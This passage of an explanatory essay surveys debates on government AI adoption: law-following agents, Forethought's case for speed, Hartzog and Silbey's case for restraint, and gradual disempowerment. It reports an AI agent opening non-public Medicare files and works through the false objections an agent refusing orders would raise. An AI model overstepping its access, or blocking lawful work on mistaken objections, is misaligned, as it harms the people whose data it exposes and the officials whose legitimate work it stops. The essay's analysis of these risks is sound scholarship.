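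Some of the proposals do not need the government's agreement. Watchdog groups could track AI procurement and request documents, and researchers at AI companies could individually pledge not to work on certain uses. The researchers have some power to enforce such a pledge because their employers need them. In the California case, 38 people working in AI filed a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. But outsiders can monitor only what they can discover, and Forethought itself doubts that they would make much difference in secret programmes.

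### AI agents that refuse illegal acts

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes building the refusal into the AI. AI agents would obey a broad set of laws even when ordered to break them, and this would matter most for agents that do government work. If an official told an agent to break into the medical records of opposition politicians, the agent would refuse, as a human subordinate should. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

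Developers would have to train agents to behave this way, and a statute could bar agencies from deploying an agent until tests show that it does. An agency should not run those tests alone, because the proposal is partly meant to restrain agencies. An auditor who reports to Congress could try thousands of illegal instructions on each new version, including some disguised as routine work.

The Anthropic case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an order is legal. In March 2026 an AI agent might have received an order to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems. One court later found a designation behind that order unlawful, while another, whose judges were divided, upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. No agent could have settled in advance whether the order was legal. It could refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that a court has already forbidden, and send doubtful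 ones to a human lawyer who has to sign for them. Forethought lists as open problems which laws agents should follow, how they should judge whether an act would break one, and where the law should require this of them.

Even an accurate agent would often be wrong when it objected, because most orders are legal. Suppose officials give 100,000 orders, of which 100 are illegal. An agent that recognises 95% of the illegal orders and wrongly objects to 1% of the legal ones would object 1,094 times and be right in only 95 cases. If every objection stopped the work, officials would soon demand a way to turn objections off. Sending the objections to a lawyer would be more practical, since the lawyer would review only about one order in 90, but the lawyer would need enough independence to say no to officials.

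There are two replies to the objection that such an agent would let software, or the company that trained it, overrule an elected government. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and the agent's limits would come from the legislature instead of a company's terms of service. The proposal fits the Pentagon's own principle better than Anthropic's exclusions did, since an agent that follows the law is available for all lawful uses. It would not have satisfied Amodei, who was concerned that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. It would also give little protection against a leader who controlled the legislature and could make the abuse legal.

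Suppliers now have a reason not to build law-following agents on their own initiative. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating it, even with good motives, and the Pentagon may exclude the company if the Pentagon considers those tasks authorised and necessary. National Law Review warns that the ruling could also cover ordinary commercial features, such as the ability to push an update or to cut off a customer who does not pay. Law-following agents would therefore probably need a mandate from Congress or a request from the Pentagon. With such agents, the Pentagon would keep every lawful use of AI, but it would no longer be the only one to decide, at the moment of acting, whether a use was lawful.

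## Should governments adopt AI faster or hold back?

Rules about how government AI must behave don't settle how much AI governments should use, or how soon. Some researchers think a government using far less AI than the companies it regulates will become unable to regulate them. Others think AI weakens public institutions even when it works as intended, so adopting it faster would only harm more of them.

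### The case for speed

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes the case for speed. It is about the US federal government, though much of the argument could apply to other democracies. It has five steps:

1. The federal government uses AI less than the private sector does, and the gap will probably widen.
2. Advanced AI will cause problems, such as new kinds of cyberattack and AI agents that nobody supervises, which a government with its present abilities cannot handle.
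3. Groups that use AI well will gain money and influence, so a government that does not use it will lose power to them.
4. Pressure to automate will keep rising, and an agency that waits will eventually have to automate in a hurry.
5. Agencies should therefore start now, while they have time to test systems and train staff.

Evidence from early 2025 suggests that the public sector was slower than companies to adopt AI. Private employers' job adverts were four times as likely to concern AI as public ones, and public-sector workers reported using AI less than most Americans. Agencies have since listed many more uses, though most were still pilots. The causes of delay mostly predate AI, and include outdated computers, convoluted procurement and a shortage of specialists. Officials also risk blame if something new fails and gain little if it works, whereas a company that falls behind may lose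 its customers.

Forethought adds that if AI progress accelerates, even a constant delay will produce a growing gap. The absolute gap will grow, but the ratio may not. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, and agencies use models that are two years old. When the best model can do eight-hour tasks, the agencies' model can do two-hour ones. A year later, the best model can do 16-hour tasks and the agencies' model can do four-hour ones. The difference has grown from six hours to 12, but the best model can still do tasks four times as long.

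The argument for adopting AI quickly is much stronger for security work than for most office work. An agency that defends a network against attackers who use the newest model has to keep up with them. An office that summarises letters only needs a model that is good enough, and even if it stays two years behind, its model will improve every year.

The third step also applies inside government. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. If other departments have little expertise, those with it may take on more and more responsibilities because they can handle them, without anyone planning to seize power. Officials could also come to rely on systems that somebody has subtly shaped to favour an agenda.

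### An agent in a Medicare portal

A recent incident in Australia tests the second step. On 10 September 2026, Australia learned from OpenAI that an AI agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This had happened 84 days earlier, on 18 June.

Australia would not have protected itself by holding back from AI in its own offices, because other people's agents can reach a government's systems whether or not the government uses agents itself. The government also depended on the company to find and report the problem. A less careful company, or one that wanted to avoid embarrassment, might have said nothing.

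But the incident supports a narrower kind of investment than faster AI adoption across government. A portal needs access controls to keep such an agent out of files it has no right to open. To discover an intrusion afterwards, the government needs a log of who opened which file and somebody to examine it. AI could help examine the log, since people cannot read millions of entries, but giving every official a chatbot would have made no difference. Government AI agents with access to Medicare files could add to the danger, because an intruder who took control of one would gain its access.

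### Does early adoption prevent a rush?

The fourth step is that delaying adoption now leads to rushed adoption later. Forethought imagines an agency automating after a conspicuous failure, with little time for testing. By then, the best systems will be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and there may be fewer suppliers. A failure could increase demand for AI if AI might have prevented it. For example, if foreign hackers broke into an agency with outdated defences, politicians would demand that it modernise within months.

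It is easier to show that haste is dangerous than to show that waiting leads to haste. The agencies behind Robodebt and the Veterans Affairs contract review both rushed, but not because they had put off automation for too long. Australia's department had matched the same data for years and had run a pilot, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs already had a contract for a language model. Politicians set the deadlines, and the agencies' earlier experience did not protect them.

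Experience does help if an office learns something it can use under pressure. For example, the results of HMRC's randomised Copilot trial would be useful to a minister who wanted to replace staff with Copilot next month. Robodebt's pilot produced no such knowledge because the department did not properly evaluate it. Starting early is therefore of little use unless the agency also measures the results. Forethought itself concedes that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than they can safely manage.

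### Dependence, willingness and the AI race

Early adoption could also weaken regulation. A minister whose department runs on AI has a reason not to restrict its AI suppliers, since restrictions might disrupt her own services. Microsoft may already have some of this protection because so many government offices use its software.

Supporters of faster adoption reply that a government without AI expertise would have to leave regulation to the companies anyway, and that having its own specialists and a choice of suppliers would reduce any one company's leverage. This is a good reason to hire experts but a weaker reason to buy software, because a government can learn a great deal from employing experts to test AI models without using those models in its benefit decisions.

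A related objection is that governments fail to regulate AI because they do not want to, and that more efficient officials would not change this. Regulation needs both willingness and ability. A disaster can make politicians willing within a week, but hiring and vetting specialists takes much longer, so it makes sense to build the ability before it is clear that governments will use it.

Government spending on AI may also increase investment in the technology, and so leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Ordinary office licences probably have little effect, because AI companies have far more private customers. Military adoption is a greater worry, since other countries may see it as a threat and automate their own forces faster, with less testing.

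### Preparing for a weak state or a sudden rush

Forethought prefers measures that make adoption both faster and safer, and does not recommend speed everywhere. It says no single measure controls adoption across the federal government. The government could raise salaries for technical staff, replace old IT systems, and let one agency's security approval of a product count at another. Forethought also wants clearer distinctions between low-risk and high-risk uses, because agencies have interpreted the American definition of "high-impact" AI differently for similar tools.

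Forethought argues that safeguards should be few and easy to apply, because an overworked agency will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when it needs them most. This is a real constraint, but agencies can also use it as an excuse. An agency should not be free to stop giving people reasons for a refusal just because it finds this burdensome.

Because Forethought expects adoption to stay slow, it also recommends preparing for two bad futures. In one, the federal government becomes too weak to respond to serious dangers from AI. Independent auditors, individual states or foreign governments would then have to do part of its work, and AI companies would need safety rules of their own. In the other, a crisis leads the government to adopt advanced AI very quickly. Outside experts could prepare by forming teams ready to join an agency at short notice, and by developing tools and having them tested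 beforehand.

Preparing for a sudden rush carries little risk, since an expert team that nobody calls on costs only money. Substitutes for a weak state are riskier. If private auditors become the only people able to test AI systems, companies may choose the lenient ones, and Congress will feel less need to pay for public testing. Such substitutes would need a plan for returning the work to government.

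Forethought also wants qualified staff to be able to step in if an automated system fails. These staff have to keep practising the work the system normally does, which reduces the savings from automation. The argument for restraint starts with what happens when an institution doesn't keep its staff in practice.

### The case for restraint

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". They include universities and the press as well as courts and agencies, and by AI they mean systems that predict or make decisions as well as chatbots. Their argument rests on the idea of affordances, the features of a tool that invite some uses and discourage others. In outline, it runs:

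1. Institutions last because the people in them pass on their skills, make decisions that others can question, and learn to cooperate.
2. AI invites people to hand over their work, skip deliberation and turn to a machine instead of a colleague.
3. Offices under pressure to save time and money will accept the invitation, whatever their guidelines say.
4. Institutions that use AI will therefore become rigid and lose the public's belief in them, and an institution in that condition cannot survive.

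Hartzog and Silbey argue that, because of AI's effect on expertise, "the institution is undermined" whether the AI is right or wrong. When it is right, people stop practising and the office no longer values their skill. When the AI is wrong, its errors spread unless somebody finds and repairs them.

This argument is too broad, because it would also count against a judge's law clerk. A judge who relies on a good clerk gets less practice at research, and a bad clerk makes extra work. The important difference is that a clerk learns from the work and may one day become a judge. If AI does the clerk's job, the judge may get an equally good draft, but the work no longer trains someone who might replace her.

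The resulting loss can be large without showing up in any trial. Suppose an office has 40 senior caseworkers who each stay for 20 years, so it must promote two juniors a year to replace those who leave. If AI takes over much of the junior work and the office trains only one replacement a year, it will have 39 senior caseworkers after one year, 30 after ten and 20 after 20. A three-month trial would show only that people were working faster. AI may let the remaining 20 do as much as 40 did, but the office would have half as many people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

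Hartzog and Silbey's second mechanism is that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points at which people reflect and object. They imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 in unpaid tax but cannot explain how its new AI system calculated the figure. Without an explanation, the taxpayer cannot contest the reasoning or know whether her neighbour would receive the same demand. AI also removes people who might refuse. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who did not report an apparent American missile attack to his superiors. The warning was a system error. They argue that an AI system has nothing to lose and no impulse to challenge an order. Law-following AI might refuse in some cases, but probably not in those where a person would refuse on a hunch that the warning system is broken.

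Robodebt and the cancelled humanities grants fit this mechanism well, though Robodebt did not use modern AI, and ChatGPT's stored answers helped the grant holders in court. Whether people can contest a decision depends heavily on what records the agency keeps and whether someone outside it can overturn the result.

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of recipients, 54% thought the colleague who sent it less creative and 42% less trustworthy. This shows that careless use irritates colleagues, but not that it damages an institution. Of the three charges, isolation has the least support for public offices, although Paul Horwitz, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, calls it probably the most indisputable. The British official with a hearing disability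 who could relax in meetings because of Copilot's transcripts was, if anything, less isolated than before.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, thinks Hartzog and Silbey distort their conclusion by describing institutions at their best. In the abstract of his response, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he asks what they are comparing AI with. They admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but do not examine how much AI might help. Perlman, who disclosed that Claude helped him draft the response, argues that someone who cannot afford a lawyer should compare a chatbot with no help, not with a competent lawyer. The German claimant whom 25 lawyers turned down was in this position.

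If a benefits agency takes 18 months to decide a claim, people may already regard the agency as useless, and an imperfect AI tool that cuts the wait to six months could restore some of their trust. But whether the agency should adopt the tool also depends on what else it could do with the money, such as hiring caseworkers or simplifying the form.

Horwitz sees Perlman as weighing costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey in effect apply a precautionary principle. That principle is to avoid a catastrophic and irreversible harm even if its probability is uncertain. But an institution can also fail irreversibly by not adapting, so precaution alone does not favour either side.

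Governments would do better to ask which parts of AI adoption are hard to reverse than whether to adopt it faster or hold back. An agency can switch off a chatbot in a day, but it may need years to rebuild a claims department after dismissing the people who knew how it worked. Caution is therefore a stronger reason to keep experienced staff and a working manual process than to refuse the tool.

Horwitz also argues that trust in institutions, and people's commitment to their roles, were declining long before AI, and that AI is speeding up the decline. If he is right, a further fall in trust after an institution adopts AI would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

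### AI itself, present designs or careless use?

Hartzog and Silbey's argument supports different policies depending on exactly what they object to, and their wording varies. In their January 2026 draft, they blame AI's "current core functionality" but also say that AI will seriously harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". In a closing warning quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they instead blame AI's "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment" and call for rules, which would be pointless if no use could be safe.

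Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of today's language models, praises Hartzog and Silbey's article but reads it as a claim about present designs. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he wanted "Generative" added to its title. That would be too narrow, since the article also discusses facial recognition and systems that predict reoffending. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey think the harm mostly occurs when AI works exactly as intended, so misuse is not their main complaint.

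The harms they describe have different causes, and it helps to separate them:

| Harm | Would a better model prevent it? | Would more careful use reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or mistaken output | Partly | Yes, if someone has time to check |
| Loss of skill | No, because people would hand over more work | Yes, if staff keep deciding some cases unaided |
| Decisions without reasons | Partly, if the model can show how it reached an answer | Yes, if an official must give reasons and others can overturn them |
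| Less contact between colleagues | No | Yes, if the office keeps joint work and discussion |

A better model would not prevent every harm, which supports Hartzog and Silbey against Marcus. But careful use would reduce every harm, so Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion depends mainly on the third step of their argument, that offices under pressure will not be careful. That is an empirical claim, and public bodies differ in how careful they are. England's courts have introduced AI much more carefully than American veterans' hospitals, but even those courts have not yet shown that their judges will keep checking its output once the novelty has worn off.

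This reading also makes sense of the proposals in Hartzog and Silbey's article. In *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the tension between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its incremental remedies, and the case for tools built for one institution instead of general chatbots. If a court could safely use a tool designed around its own procedures, AI as such is not a death sentence. A government persuaded by the argument would restrict which tools officials may use and for what, without needing to ban AI altogether.

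### States that become too strong or too weak

Those who argue for speed treat a more capable government as an improvement, but capable governments can also oppress people. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, therefore consider two opposite dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a free society needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and citizens strong enough to control the state.

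AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control people so thoroughly that they could no longer resist, which Bullock and colleagues call a "despotic Leviathan". If powerful AI instead spread quickly among companies, criminals and other private groups, the result might be an "absent Leviathan", a government that could not keep up and that people stopped obeying or relying on. Bullock likewise warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors will outmaneuver governments that move too slowly, while governments that move too fast with too few safeguards risk enabling surveillance.

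On this view, how much AI a government uses matters less than whether the bodies that check the government gain as much from it as those that wield force. A country where the police analyse every phone record with AI, while judges and auditors still read paper files, could move towards despotism even if it adopted AI slowly overall. The same country might be safer with more AI if the courts and parliament received it first.

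Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to single decisions, to how agencies are organised and to democracy as a whole. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight, and rules that can change as the technology does. The framework is weak because it can explain almost any bad result, whether the state grows too strong or too weak. To be useful to a government, it would need a way to tell in advance which side of the corridor the country is closer to.

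The evidence so far doesn't support a single answer even within one country, because one part of a state can become too strong while another becomes too weak. In the United States, the government threatened an AI company for refusing to let the military use its model for surveillance, while federal courts struggled with lawsuits that people had written with chatbots.

### Institutions that stop needing people

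Both sides of the argument about speed assume that a working institution serves the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question this assumption. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without them, and that AI could end this dependence without any sudden takeover. Their argument has four main steps:

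1. People influence large systems openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need their work.
2. Competition will push organisations to replace people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse will lose to those that do not.
3. As the need for people declines, so does the pressure to satisfy them, and their open influence weakens too.
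4. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to use another to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on influencing the government that might have stopped them.

The second step is easiest to see in the economy. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needed. Citizens might even become richer through state payments while having less and less say in government. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and, in the worst case, lead to human extinction. They also say nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

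This differs from the institutional decay that Hartzog and Silbey fear. A tax office might answer within a minute and never make an error while the government above it ignored what taxpayers wanted. AI that follows the law would not be enough to help if the laws themselves no longer served people.

The claim about competition is much weaker for public bodies than for companies. A firm that keeps expensive human staff may go bankrupt, but no rival can put a social court out of business for keeping its judges. Forethought uses this lack of competition to explain why governments adopt AI slowly. Competitive pressure is stronger where people can go elsewhere, such as to private arbitration instead of a civil court, and strongest between armed forces. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition leads institutions to stop needing people, ordinary courts and benefit offices should be among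 the last to do so.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique that compares several such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress could stall, or the disruption that AI causes could interrupt it. The argument behind these scenarios requires AI to become good enough to replace people in nearly every role, even if progress is uneven. A long pause would give governments time to protect people's influence.

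Oil-rich countries offer a rough test, since their governments also depend less on their citizens' work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, while the United Arab Emirates became rich without giving its elected representatives the power to block a law. This suggests that existing institutions can preserve people's influence after the government comes to need their taxes less. Norway is only weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, however, because it still needs people as workers, officials and soldiers. AI could reduce all these needs together, including the need for officials who might refuse an illegal order.

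### Slow diffusion

All these warnings lose some urgency if AI takes decades to change how institutions work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that it will. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products, and the much slower stage in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because testing, regulation and building trust take time.

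Narayanan and Kapoor are not enthusiasts for automation. Hartzog and Silbey rely on the pair's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, for the argument that AI can predict people's behaviour well only "if nothing else changes". But unlike Hartzog and Silbey, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to find and correct problems, and that governments should concentrate on becoming more resilient instead of preparing for a sudden break.

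Much of what has happened inside public bodies supports them. Faster drafting saved British tax officials only minutes a day, and AI cannot speed up American retirement claims much while staff must still carry paper files out of a mine. Rapid improvements in models may therefore increase a ministry's output only slowly, which also makes the gap Forethought describes less alarming for everyday work.

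Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, a slow institution can still get into trouble because the public can adopt it faster. A person who wants to sue or claim a benefit can start using a chatbot immediately, without procurement or training, while the court that receives the claim may need years to redesign its service. This difference in speed caused the surges in Germany's social courts.

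The DOGE cases qualify their view in another way, because nobody made the officials test their tools first. AI spreads slowly in important work only when people enforce the rules that slow it down. A leader can remove those rules much faster than an agency can learn to use AI well.

### What would count against each view

The five positions make different predictions, though none of them comes with a date or a precise measure:

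| Position | What it predicts that others deny | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Governments that wait will become too weak or adopt AI in a rush | Late adopters respond to a crisis carefully, or early adopters rush just as often |
| Hartzog and Silbey | AI weakens institutions even when it works as intended | After years with AI, staff are as skilled without it and the public trusts their decisions as much |
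| Bullock and colleagues | AI can make the state too strong or too weak, so neither speed nor restraint is safe in itself | Governments gain powerful AI without new safeguards, and citizens can still control them as well as before |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence even if AI obeys its owners and nobody plans to seize power | Governments that no longer need people's work or taxes still do what they want |
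| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI takes decades to transform important work, so institutions can adapt | Many organisations successfully hand high-stakes decisions to AI within a few years |

Hartzog and Silbey's claim about skill is the easiest to test soon. A benefits agency could give an AI tool to half its offices, chosen at random, and once a year have caseworkers in all the offices decide the same practice claims without it. If the caseworkers who normally use AI made more mistakes after two or three years, the agency could require them to handle some real cases unaided. The results would also help settle the disagreement with Forethought by showing whether gradual adoption leaves an office better prepared or less able to work if the system fails.

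The evidence about Kulveit and colleagues' prediction would come much later. By the time a government no longer needed its citizens' work, people might have lost the influence they would need to change course. Anyone who takes the prediction seriously has to watch for earlier signs, such as wages providing a smaller share of tax revenue or a government needing fewer people's cooperation to carry out its orders.
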